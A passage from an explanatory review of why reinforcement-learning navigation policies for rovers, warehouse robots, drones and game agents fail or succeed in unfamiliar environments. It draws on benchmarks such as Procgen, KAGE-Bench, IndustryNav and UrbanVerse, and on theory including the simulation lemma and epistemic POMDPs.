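Training on rough terrain also stopped helping when gravity changed. A policy trained under Earth's gravity on rigid ground with craters, rocks and undulations survived 98% of episodes on new ground of that kind. Under lunar gravity it survived 43%, about the same as the 45% for a policy trained only on flat ground. The rough-trained policy survived 33% of episodes on flat, simulated sand under Earth's gravity. Casadesus Vila and colleagues suspect that the sand result is partly due to the policy not having encountered their soil model before, so it may exaggerate the difficulty of real sand.

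One of their policies did work under both lunar and Earth gravity. It was trained on rough and soft ground, with gravity set at random between the Moon's and Earth's. Its average survival rate stayed above 83% under Earth gravity and 95% under lunar gravity in all the main tests, which included slopes of up to 20°. Since its training covered both gravities, the result supports training on a broad range of conditions but doesn't show that the policy would work outside that range.

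Route-finding policies also transfer better in one direction than the other. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) reports on navigation policies that were each trained on maps from one generator and tested on maps from all of them. The policy trained on sparse maps succeeded more than 93% of the time on sparse maps but 3.3% of the time in mazes, where it drove straight towards the goal and into the walls. The policy trained on mazes succeeded 75.1% of the time in mazes and did better on sparse maps (84.6%) because they were easier.

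Adam's square with ten obstacles is much more like a sparse map than a maze. In a dense forest or a mine tunnel, something usually blocks the straight line to the goal. A policy that had learned little more than to drive straight towards the goal could pass the lunar test fairly often but be useless in a forest or mine.

### A new warehouse

A policy can perform worse even in a new building of a familiar kind. In *IndustryNav*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated warehouses with moving forklifts, ground robots and workers. Warehouses are far more regular than farms or craters, but the experiment has the controls that the farm study lacks.

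The team trained policies with PPO and with DAgger, which learns by imitating an expert planner. For each method, they trained one policy in warehouses 1 to 18 and another in all 24. They then tested every policy on the same 24 routes in warehouses 19 to 24. None of these routes had appeared in training, and only the policies trained in all 24 warehouses had encountered the layouts before.

| Policy | Test layouts | Reached the goal | Collision ratio |
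|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Familiar | 66.67% | 18.98% |
| PPO | Unseen | 41.67% | 25.45% |
| DAgger | Familiar | 45.83% | 16.12% |
| DAgger | Unseen | 25.00% | 29.63% |

With both methods, the policy reached fewer goals in unseen layouts and had a higher collision ratio, which is the share of forward moves in which the robot covered less than 95% of the commanded distance, usually because something was in the way. Imprecise stopping doesn't fully explain the drop in goals reached, because PPO's success rate still fell from 75% to 58% when Li and colleagues counted any finish within 10 metres of the goal as a success.

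All the policies attempted the same routes, so harder test routes can't explain the drop, though they could explain an ordinary generalisation gap. But the policy with familiar layouts had also trained on a third more warehouses than the policy it was compared with, and some of its advantage may come from that extra variety. Li and colleagues call the results descriptive because they did not match the training budgets or repeat the training with different random seeds. PPO's drop from 16 to 10 of only 24 routes is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points if the routes are treated as independent. DAgger's similar drop makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

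A collision does not end an episode in IndustryNav, so some of the successful runs include collisions. Under the farm study's rule, where the first collision counts as a failure, the success rates would be the same or lower. Li and colleagues also ran A*, a classical route-finding algorithm, with access to the full map. In their main comparison, across all 24 warehouses, it reached every goal with a collision ratio of 5.55%. The learned policies did not have that map, so the comparison is unequal, but A*'s success shows that the routes were passable. We don't know whether the routes in the lunar scenes were.

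### Policies that travel better

Some policies work well in unfamiliar places. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes an indoor navigation policy that researchers pretrained and then improved with reinforcement learning. The policy succeeded in 90.1% of 1,010 tasks in crowded scenes of cylinders and cubes, which had none of the furniture found in a home. It had scored 88.1% before the reinforcement learning, so nearly all of this ability came from pretraining. The paper also attributes the policy's ability to run in a different simulator to pretraining.

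*GemNav* (2026) reports the physical test closest to a forest, using a multimodal language model that learned to navigate from a recorded dataset. After trials in urban and industrial settings, the same model guided two robots over irregular natural ground with trees and dense vegetation. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, reached the goal in seven out of seven trials, and a small wheeled rover that was new to the model succeeded in two out of three. These results are encouraging, but the ANYmal count covers only uninterrupted trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 65% would still succeed in all seven about one time in twenty. The model is also not a rover policy trained by reinforcement learning, and its training data did not come from planetary terrain.

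Much larger datasets have also produced good results in new places. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports an 86% success rate after training on 3,600 hours of driving. But training on varied data from Earth doesn't guarantee success on other worlds. In *OWLS* (2026), Ku, Tevere and colleagues tested NoMaD, a navigation model trained on more than 100 hours of data from various robots and environments. It reached the goal on 23% of simulated Martian terrains and 35% of simulated lunar ones. The team's own planner, which uses a vision-language model to identify drivable ground, reached the goal on 58% to 60% of the same Martian terrains and 75% to 77% of the lunar ones.

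Unfamiliar terrain only partly explains NoMaD's low scores. The model cannot take coordinates as a goal, so Ku and colleagues had it generate many paths and chose the one that came closest to the goal. These paths rarely covered the passable ground in that direction, and in all 77 of NoMaD's failures on Mars, the rover stopped making progress. Ku and colleagues treat NoMaD as a reference point rather than a matched baseline, because the test combined unfamiliar ground with a type of goal the model was not built for.

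## Why do reinforcement learning agents fail outside their training environments?

A policy can fail in a new environment because it has memorised its training layouts, because it relies on incidental details of their appearance, or because the same commands move the robot differently. It can also fail because it can't identify which kind of environment it is in and hasn't learned how to act under that uncertainty. In the farm rover's lunar test, the map, the colours and the gravity all changed at once, so the failures can't be traced to individual changes. Most of the evidence about causes comes from video games and simple simulators, where researchers can control what changes and run millions of trials.

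### Memorised layouts

A rover that trains on 50 maps can earn full reward by recognising each map and repeating a route that worked there. It gets no extra reward for learning anything more general. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a similar fault in robots that learn by imitation. If every demonstration shows the robot grasping at the same coordinate, the policy may keep reaching for that coordinate after the object has moved.

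Memorisation is easy to miss. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) point out in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that researchers typically test an agent in the environment it trained in, where memorising is enough to do well.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a video game, CoinRun, for measuring the problem. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others that it has never encountered. (Later work also used CoinRun to study agents that pursue the wrong goal.)

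*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extended the idea to 16 games, together called Procgen. The seed determines a level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects appear. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so Procgen tests agents on new maps and appearances but not on random changes in how the world responds. In the usual set-up, an agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on levels from the full range.

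In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on only 50 levels of the Procgen game Maze. As training continued, the agent's score on new mazes fell, ending below that of the random policy it had started from.

### What a gap means without a baseline

A useless policy, such as a rover that never moves, can have no gap between its training and test scores. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should also report a "random floor", the score of an agent that chooses actions at random on the same levels.

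Keshari trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, for 8 million steps, and tested it on 100 new levels. PPO's policy assigns a probability to each action. At test time, one can draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the likeliest action, and Keshari tried both. These are the results for five of the games:

| Game | Random play, new levels | PPO, drawing actions, new levels | PPO, likeliest action, new levels | Gap, drawing actions |
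|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Miner and Heist have almost the same gap, but on new levels the policy scored five times as much as random play in Miner, while its score in Heist was indistinguishable from random play. Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so these scores correspond to the policy completing about 29% of new levels and random play about 32%.

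In Heist, the gap between training levels and new ones widened with longer training. After 25 million steps, the policy completed about 69% of its training levels, twice the rate of random play on those levels, but still only 30% of new ones. Almost all of its improvement was limited to levels it had already played. Keshari also ran more copies of the game in parallel for this test, so training length isn't the only difference between the two Heist policies.

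Test performance also depends on how the agent selects actions from its policy. The same Miner policy looks competent if it samples from its action probabilities, but does worse than random if it always takes the most likely action. Keshari audited the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 tested on new levels. All 11 sampled actions for policies like PPO's, and nine did so without explicitly setting the rule at evaluation. That doesn't make their published numbers wrong, but few of those projects seem to have chosen the rule deliberately.

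This critique comes from a single author who tested one algorithm on half of the Procgen games, mostly with short training. Random play is also a very low bar. The original Procgen researchers normalised scores against a stricter baseline, a policy trained without seeing the screen. On that scale, where 1 is the top reference score, Keshari's CoinRun policy scored only 0.14 on new levels despite beating random play. The recommendation is still sensible, since measuring a random-play baseline takes minutes. The farm study had no such baseline.

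### Incidental appearance

A policy that learns from camera images can base its actions on any image feature that correlated with reward during training, including background colour. The Procgen benchmark isn't well suited to studying this, because a new level changes the artwork and the layout together.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of visual changes using 34 pairs of training and test versions of a running-and-jumping game. The two versions in each pair have the same physics and reward but differ in one visual setting.

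They also show what a change of appearance amounts to mathematically. Let $s$ be the true state of the game, $o$ the image, and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ the probability of that image under visual settings $\xi$. A policy $\pi$ that reacts only to the current image then behaves like a policy that acts directly on the state:

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

If $\xi$ changes, $\pi_\xi$ changes too, even though the network's weights stay the same. Changing how the environment looks therefore has the same effect as keeping the environment fixed and replacing the policy.

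Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO ten times on each pair, with these average success rates:

| What changed | Training appearance | New appearance |
|---|---|---|
| The character | 76% | 60% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Colour of the layout | 86% | 32% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Image filters, such as brightness and hue | 83% | 11% |

Holding down "right" and "jump" while ignoring the images succeeds 59% of the time, although it incurs heavy penalties for jumping. The trained policy succeeded less often than this when given a new background, layout colour, lighting or filter, so the images were misleading it.

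Under the filters, the policy could still run and jump, and it covered almost 90% as much distance as before, but it usually failed to finish. The contrast arises partly because success requires a distance of 490, and a near-perfect run covers about 500. An agent that stops slightly short counts as a failure, as would a rover that stopped just outside its goal area.

The averages also depend on which changes the researchers picked. They chose the 34 pairs after a pilot study to include both mild and severe failures, so the table doesn't show the effect of a typical change of appearance. Within the background group, a policy trained on black lost 92% of its success rate on purple, while one trained on red, green and blue lost 19% on three other colours. The scoring was generous, however, because it used each run's best result from any point in training, even on the new appearance. A rover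 team can't choose the best version of a policy by its score in a place the rover has never visited.

*Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Ou, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to robotics, using a 56-gram drone with an event camera. Each pixel in the camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes, which happens mostly where an edge moves across the view. The team trained a policy with PPO in a simulator that represents a scene by the edges of its obstacles and leaves out any pattern on the walls.

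They then tested the policy in a more realistic simulator, on 30 obstacle courses shown in two appearances with the obstacles in the same places. One appearance had bare surfaces and strong shadows, and the other looked like a sports hall, with court markings, wall panels and bands of windows. For comparison, they trained a second PPO policy on depth images, which record the distance to each surface.

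| Policy | Bare surfaces | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|
| Event camera | 25 of 30 (83%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Depth images | 30 of 30 (100%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |

The geometry was the same, so appearance is the obvious explanation for the event policy's drop in performance. In the sports hall, 54% of the event camera's pixels were active, compared with 25% in the bare scene and 15% in training. A painted line on the floor moves across the camera's view as an obstacle's edge does, but it doesn't affect distance measurements.

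The 13-point drop amounts to only four flights, however, and its standard error is about 11 points if the flights are independent, so the evidence for its size is weak. Another event-camera policy, trained on realistically rendered events, improved from 40% to 53%. This change is just as uncertain, but it makes it less likely that the sports hall was harder for every event-based policy.

The depth policy also had an unfair advantage, because the simulator calculated its images from the exact geometry, without noise. The appearance of a surface can also affect a real depth camera, as it did the Leo Rover's on basalt. A different sensor changes which features of a site can cause errors, but probably does not eliminate them.

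### Changed dynamics

A change in soil or gravity can make a policy fail even if every image stays the same, as happened to the Moon-trained humanoids on Earth. A policy doesn't store the laws of motion separately from its learned behaviour, so it can't adjust when those laws change unless it can detect the difference from its recent movements.

Malik and colleagues restate a classical result, the simulation lemma, which limits how much such a change can cost. It compares two environments with the same states and actions. At every step, their rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ and their probabilities for what happens next by at most $\xi_{tr}$. Over a run of $H$ steps, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the values of any policy $\pi$ in the two environments satisfy

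$$|V_1(\pi) - V_2(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$$

If new soil changes the outcome of a command once in a thousand steps but does not change the reward, the policy's score on a 50-step drive can change by at most 0.05. On a 1,000-step drive, the limit is 1, which is the full range of possible scores. The score may change by much less if the rover corrects its errors along the way, but small differences have more room to add up on a long drive.

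The lemma doesn't help much with most changes of soil or gravity, because $\xi_{tr}$ can be as high for a small difference in where the rover ends up as for a large one. In a simulator without randomness, wheels that slip 1% more bring the rover to a slightly different state every time, so $\xi_{tr}$ takes its maximum value of 1.

The same weakness appears outside robotics. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) review reinforcement learning for heating and ventilation and write that policies trained in one building rarely transfer to others. Some tests in their benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings vary the climate, size and insulation while keeping the controls and reward fixed, and others change which equipment the policy controls. Few rover experiments separate changes in the physics from changes in the robot's controls so clearly.

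### Similar environments can still be hard

If a group of environments are nearly alike, and each is easy to solve, it seems that training should quickly find one policy for all of them. Malik and colleagues prove that this can be false. Their proof starts with a condition that they call Weak Proximity:

- The environments have the same states and actions.
- Their rewards and transition probabilities are close, in the same sense as in the simulation lemma.
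- One policy is optimal, or nearly so, from the starting state in every environment.

They then add more help. Each environment on its own has a simple optimal policy that an algorithm can find efficiently, and the algorithm can try any action from any state without having to drive there first. Even so, there are groups of environments in which finding a policy that does well on average takes a number of trials that grows at least as fast as

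$$\min\left(|\mathcal{A}|^H,\ 2^d\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. "Doing well" here means coming within 0.25 of the best simple policy. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, the expression is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

The proof uses a tree in which each choice of action leads down a separate branch. Several routes through the tree may be equally good in one environment, but only one is good in all of them, and solving the environments one at a time doesn't reveal it. The rewards differ by only about $1/H$ per step. The same result holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities differ by about $1/H$, so even a small change in dynamics can be enough.

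Training can be efficient under a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, in which a single policy is nearly optimal in every environment from every state, not only from the start. An algorithm can then build the policy one step at a time. It tries each action in a sample of environments, adds the immediate reward to an estimate of the highest reward that could follow, and keeps the action with the highest average total. This works because the shared policy can earn close to the highest later reward in every environment. Under Weak Proximity, earning that reward might require different behaviour in each environment.

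The number of environments the algorithm samples at each step is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{2H|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the sampling error one is willing to accept and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. For 50 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about two million. That is still a lot of environments, but it grows far more slowly with the length of the drive than $2^H$ does.

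These results concern how hard it is to find a general policy, and the impossibility result describes the worst case. Nobody has shown that craters and fields are as hard as the tree in the proof. The positive result is even narrower because it requires every environment to respond to actions in exactly the same way, with no randomness. It could apply to a rover with several possible goals on the same ground, but not to one that moves to new soil. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting.

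This distinction is still useful for rovers. Even when two sites look and behave almost alike, a single policy for both can be hard to learn. Learning one is easier if the same response is right wherever the rover ends up, including after it has left its intended route.

### Not knowing which environment it is

Suppose a rover can cross a patch of ground by a left or right track, only one of which is firm. It earns a reward of 1 for crossing and 0 for failing. The firm track is on the left in 90% of the training maps but only 50% of the test maps.

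A policy that always goes left scores 0.9 in training and 0.5 in the test. Another policy tries left and, if the ground is soft, backs out and goes right, at a cost of 0.2. It scores

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$$

in training and

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.90$$

in the test. Backing out reduces the gap from 0.40 to 0.08, although the rover knows no more about the test maps than before.

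So far, training would favour the policy that backs out. Suppose the rover also receives an orbital image of each map, from which a policy that can interpret it can tell which track is firm. A policy that has memorised the training images scores 1.00 in training, so it beats the policy that backs out. On a new map, it interprets the image correctly with some probability $q$. It never needed to back out in training, so it fails when it misreads the image, and its average score is $q$. Unless $q$ is above 90%, it does worse than the policy that backs out, which ignores the images.

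Ghosh and colleagues make this argument with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters. Looking through the enclosure windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading a map works every time in the training zoos, so training favours map reading, even if the robot will misread more than 5% of the maps in new zoos. This failure can occur even when the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos, so it is a different problem from the shift between 90% and 50% above.

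The zookeeper robot's map shows exactly where the otters are, so technically nothing is hidden from it. But the robot has trained on a limited number of maps, so it can interpret a new one in several ways and doesn't know which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat the right interpretation as a hidden part of the state. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

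Formally, let $D$ be the evidence from training and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that $M$ is the true environment given that evidence. An episode begins by drawing one environment from this distribution. The agent observes the state but not which environment it is in. The expected return of a policy in this problem is

$$J_{po}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that this equals the policy's expected return at test time if the true environment is drawn from the prior distribution used to calculate $P(M \mid D)$. That is a strong assumption for a site unlike anything the designers considered.

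The best policy for such a problem generally needs a memory, since each failed attempt is evidence about where the agent is. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. An agent guesses a picture's category. If it is wrong, it loses 1 point and guesses again, up to 20 times. They trained an agent with a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 pictures. When this agent's first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of tries. An agent that ruled out its wrong guesses did much better on new pictures, although the two had performed equally well in training.

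An agent without memory can't rule out answers it has already tried, but it can vary its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each answer with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the answer is correct. If left has a 90% chance of being correct and right has a 10% chance, the square roots are in a ratio of three to one, so the agent should go left 75% of the time. It then makes 0.6 wrong attempts on average, compared with 2 for an agent that always goes left and has 20 tries. An agent that remembers its wrong attempts averages only 0.1.

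This may explain why Keshari's Miner policy did so much better when it drew its actions at random. Keshari suggests that always taking the most likely action could make an agent repeat a failing sequence, but did not isolate the cause, and FruitBot showed the opposite pattern. The farm rover and an early version of ERNEST's controller got into similar loops. Adding randomness to every policy isn't a general solution, because Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can fail badly when the amount of randomness doesn't reflect how uncertain the agent should be.

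LEEP, an algorithm based on this theory, trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each one for differing from the combined policy. It scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on a fourth, BigFish. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, but by less. These results support the theory only indirectly, because LEEP's combined policy has no memory of its failed attempts, and four policies only roughly represent all the environments that might be the true one.

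The rover must also survive its first mistake to back out. If soft ground traps it, the policy that tries left first scores 0.9 in training and 0.5 in the test, the same as a policy that always goes left.

Ghosh and colleagues use a small example to show how much a rare disaster can matter. An action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the possible environments and loses 199 points per step in the rest. It is the best action in nearly all environments, but it loses 1 point per step on average. Choosing at random between that action and doing nothing loses only half a point per step on average.

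In another of their examples, the best choice when the environment is uncertain is not the best choice in any single environment. For a rover, suppose the firm track earns 1, the soft one loses 2, stopping earns 0, and the rover cannot tell which track is firm. Either track is worth −0.5 on average, so the rover should stop. But on every individual map, one of the tracks is better than stopping, so a policy that memorises the best action for each training map does not learn to stop.

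## Does training on more places and more robots widen the range?

The farm rover trained among trees and then moved to a simulated Moon without further training. An obvious remedy is to train one robot in more places or to train on more kinds of robot. More places help if they resemble the ones where the robot will work. With different robots, the result depends largely on how the software divides the work between a planner and a controller.

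### More locations or more hours

The best evidence on training in more places comes from small wheeled robots on pavements. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* uses recordings from an online game in which players steer real robots. After cleaning, the dataset held 4,565 hours of driving from 161 locations in 35 countries. The policy receives a camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, and it outputs speed and turning commands for the next second. It learned by imitating the players, so the results are evidence about generalisation but give little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

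The researchers tested it on the same type of robot in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, after removing all training data collected within 95 km of the test sites. They divided the routes into 30 segments of 30 to 90 metres, and each policy attempted every segment three times.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
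| The same, plus 25 hours from each test site | 0.67 | 123 m |
| Only 25 hours from the test site | 1.86 | 39 m |

The 0.86 is the number of times a person had to step in per 100 metres, not a success rate. The first two policies had very close success rates, so local data added little on a typical segment. Local data helped more over a whole route, where it nearly doubled the distance before the first failure.

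The policies trained only on local data did badly, even though their data included the test route at three of the four sites. They tended to repeat the route they had learned regardless of the goal. The Botswana policy only drove straight ahead, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine, which worsens the local-only average.

To separate locations from hours, the researchers trained 21 policies on different subsets of the data. With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate fell with the number of locations $N$ roughly as

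$$\text{failure rate} \propto N^{-0.229}$$

Doubling the number of locations reduces failures by about 15% ($2^{-0.229} \approx 0.85$). Extra hours from the same locations made a negligible difference, and about two hours per location seemed to be enough.

This helps anyone who can send a robot to many places briefly, but the improvement is slow. Halving the failure rate takes $2^{1/0.229}$, or about 21, times as many locations. The trend showed no sign of levelling off at 64 locations, but halving the failure rate from there would take about 1,300 in total. Some locations were also less useful for training than others. Policies trained on one set of eight got stuck spinning on the spot in Kenya, and adding more locations fixed this.

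Training in more places may not fix every kind of failure. The robot's most common mistake was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at a junction. The policy uses only the latest image and has no map or memory, so after exploring a dead end it can't remember to try another way.

### Streets rebuilt from video

*UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on a variety of places with reinforcement learning. The researchers took 32 three-minute clips from YouTube city-tour videos and used software to locate the objects, ground and sky in each. The software then rebuilt each street in a simulator, using a library of more than 100,000 3D objects. It made five versions of each street, with the same layout but different objects and surfaces, giving 160 scenes. The researchers used PPO to train a navigation policy in these scenes, giving it only camera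 images and the goal's relative position.

They also trained PPO policies on the same number of scenes from a procedural generator that arranges streets by fixed rules. On ten new scenes designed by artists, the success rate rose as the number of video-based layouts went from 1 to 32, but hardly rose with more procedural ones. With all 160 scenes, the video-based policy succeeded 41.9% of the time and the procedural one 9.1%. Policies trained directly on the artists' scenes succeeded only 26.5% of the time when the routes changed, so training on the test scenes did not stop policies from memorising routes.

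The video-based policy then drove two robots zero-shot on 16 real streets, with three attempts per street and routes averaging 24.6 metres. On a wheeled delivery robot, it succeeded in 77.1% of attempts. S2E, a navigation model that also trained in interactive simulation, succeeded in 47.9%, NoMaD in 33.3%, and the procedural PPO policy in 18.8%. On a four-legged robot, the video-based policy beat S2E by 31.1 percentage points.

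The gap between the two PPO policies is the most informative because they trained on the same number of scenes and only the source of the scenes differed. The gap is also too large to be due to chance on 16 streets. Liu and colleagues list the generator as having just six templates, so its 160 scenes were much less varied than one would expect from their number. The comparison with S2E is harder to interpret because the two systems differ in more than their training scenes.

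Results from indoor navigation are similar to the Leo Rover's on gravel, where varied procedural terrain added little benefit beyond domain randomisation. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, 2024) reports that agents trained on 122 scenes made by people found objects in 19.2% of tests in realistic buildings. Agents trained on about a hundred times as many procedural scenes found them in 12.5%.

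### One racetrack or many

Procedural generation worked much better for racing drones. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. The policy receives the drone's orientation and motion, its previous command and the positions of the next two gates, and sets the total thrust and three rates of rotation.

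The track generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates along it, so every track has at least one flyable path. PPO trained the policy on 96 simulated tracks in parallel. When the reward on a track stopped changing, the program usually replaced that track with a new one, making about 3,000 replacements during training.

Green and colleagues tested this policy on 40 new tracks in simulation, and it succeeded in 69.8% of runs. Policies trained with the same algorithm on a single track succeeded in none. The many-track policy also flew a real drone without crashing around four new tracks designed by people, although a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position.

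The general policy was slower than specialists flying the tracks they had trained on. Green and colleagues put the gap at 14.52%, which is the average share of the general policy's lap time that a specialist saved. Measured against the specialists' lap times, the general policy took about 18% longer on average, from 9% on one track to 37% on another.

To find out what the single-track policies had learned, the team mapped the critic's estimates around the first gate of one track. The critic is a second network that PPO trains to estimate how much reward will follow from a given position. The single-track critic gave high values only to a narrow corridor through the gate, while the many-track critic gave them to a broad region around it. This suggests that the single-track policy had learned one flight path, and that the many-track policy had learned to reach the gate from wherever it was.

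The map alone is fairly weak evidence. A critic learns from the positions the drone visits, so a narrow corridor may partly show where the drone flew during training. Two crashes strengthen the case. When the team added a gate directly on a single-track policy's usual path, the drone flew through it without needing to change course, then crashed. Another single-track policy crashed on a new track after turning the wrong way, in the direction of the first turn on its training track.

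The most likely reason procedural generation worked for drones but not for streets is that the generator made training tracks like those in the test. It also made 31 of the 40 test tracks, and people designed the other nine. When the team placed training gates at random instead, the policy's score, which combines success and speed, fell by half. Constantly replacing tracks had a much smaller effect. In a comparison without weight regularisation, it improved the score by about 10% over keeping the original 96 tracks. Green and colleagues did not test moving gates, new kinds of obstacle or tracks of a very different type.

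Training also had to include all the tracks at once. When the team trained a policy on four tracks one after another, the policy lost the ability to fly each track as soon as training on the next one began.

### How one planner can drive several robots

A policy can be useful to both wheeled and legged robots if it outputs waypoints (positions a short distance ahead) instead of wheel commands, and leaves each robot's own controller to reach them. If the next waypoint is two metres ahead and half a metre to the left, a rover's controller turns this into wheel speeds and a quadruped's turns it into steps. The planner's set of actions then stays the same for every robot, which removes one of the main obstacles to transferring a policy to a new body.

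But a waypoint that suits one body can be dangerous for another. A small robot fits through gaps that would trap a large one, and a quadruped may step over a rock that would stop a wheel. Dezons, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer*, deal with the first of these problems by giving their off-road planner the robot's width $w$ and length $\ell$. The planner generates several paths and predicts the clearance along each one:

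$$c = \frac{2d}{\max(w,\ell)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the path to the nearest obstacle. If an obstacle is 0.8 metres from the path, a robot half a metre long has a clearance of 3.2, while Adam, the 1.89-metre farm rover, has a clearance of 0.85. Adam is narrow enough to drive straight past, but because its clearance is below 1, it may not have room to turn.

In three simulated environments, this planner's success rate was on average 166% higher than NoMaD's, and it also did better in tests with a real rover among obstacles. But the planner uses laser distance measurements as well as images, so the improvement doesn't show how much the robot's dimensions helped. A robot's width and length also don't describe how well it climbs or how deeply it sinks.

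### One model for robots, drones and cars

NavFoM is a broader attempt at a shared planner. In *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it on 8.02 million navigation samples from wheeled robots, quadrupeds, drones and cars, along with 4.76 million questions and answers about images and videos. It takes a written instruction and video from one or more cameras, and outputs eight waypoints, each with a position and a heading, plus a height for drones. The model scales the waypoints differently for indoor robots, drones and cars, because a sensible next move may be a few metres for one and tens of metres for another.

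In real-world trials, wheeled robots, quadrupeds, humanoids and drones followed NavFoM's waypoints with their own local planners. In simulated buildings, NavFoM with four cameras followed instructions correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier system. Its training included searches for a fixed set of objects, such as sofas and beds. On a benchmark with a wider range of objects, it scored 45.2% without training on that benchmark, slightly above the 43.6% of the best earlier model, which had been fine-tuned. It did much worse on long outdoor drone flights, reaching the goal about 29% of the time in familiar environments, compared with 94.5% for human pilots.

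One set of weights can therefore serve very different robots, though not equally well. These scores don't show how much the variety of robots contributed, because the competing models also differ in design and amount of data. NavFoM learned from example trajectories rather than reward, so its results don't show that reinforcement learning would produce an equally broad planner.

### A new vehicle from a minute of driving

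Even with waypoints, a system has to predict how a vehicle will respond to its commands. In *CAR*, Xu, Pan and Xiao (2026) adapt a vehicle motion model using about a minute of driving. The model predicts the vehicle's next position and tilt from its current state, steering and speed. It is not a policy or a planner, but a planner could use its predictions.

CAR starts with recordings from a fleet of known vehicles. A network converts each stretch of driving, along with the vehicle's mass, tyre friction and suspension stiffness, into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists from the same vehicle closer together and those from different vehicles further apart. CAR then compares the new vehicle with the fleet. If no known vehicle is close enough, CAR classifies the new one as out-of-distribution. Otherwise, it weights each neighbour $i$ by its distance $d_i$:

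$$w_i = \frac{1/d_i^2}{\sum_j 1/d_j^2}$$

CAR keeps the closest neighbours and trains a new model on their data in proportion to these weights. If a training step would increase the error on the minute of data from the new vehicle, CAR changes it to the nearest step that would not.

Xu and colleagues tested it on three simulated vehicles and one real one, a small model car with a heavy load. These are the mean squared errors of the predictions:

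| New vehicle | Nearest neighbour's model | CAR | Trained from scratch on far more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, three times the standard mass | 1.261 | 0.632 | 0.173 |
| Simulated, light, softer suspension | 2.241 | 0.734 | 0.569 |
| Simulated, light, stiffer suspension | 0.894 | 0.696 | 0.222 |
| Physical, heavy load | 0.151 | 0.144 | 0.111 |

The largest reduction in error from the neighbour's model is 67.2%, in the second row. On the physical car the reduction is 4.6%, far smaller than the variation between predictions. CAR's error was higher in every case than that of a model trained from scratch, but CAR used far less data from the new vehicle: three recordings instead of 400 in simulation, and 45 seconds instead of 750 on the physical car.

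A large fleet helps CAR mainly because it is more likely to contain a similar vehicle. In the second row, the weighting formula gives the nearest neighbour 99% of the weight. When Xu and colleagues weighted all eight vehicles equally, the error more than doubled, to 1.674. Data from dissimilar vehicles can therefore make predictions worse, so adding more robots to the training set is not enough.

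### Pavements, buildings and regolith

Very little of this evidence comes from the kind of terrain rovers drive on. The pavement data includes parks and rural areas, but *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* leaves off-road driving to future work. UrbanVerse covers only streets, and CAR's vehicles drove on flat ground. About 61% of NavFoM's navigation samples come from indoor scenes and another 25% from web videos. Road driving and outdoor drone flights make up most of the rest.

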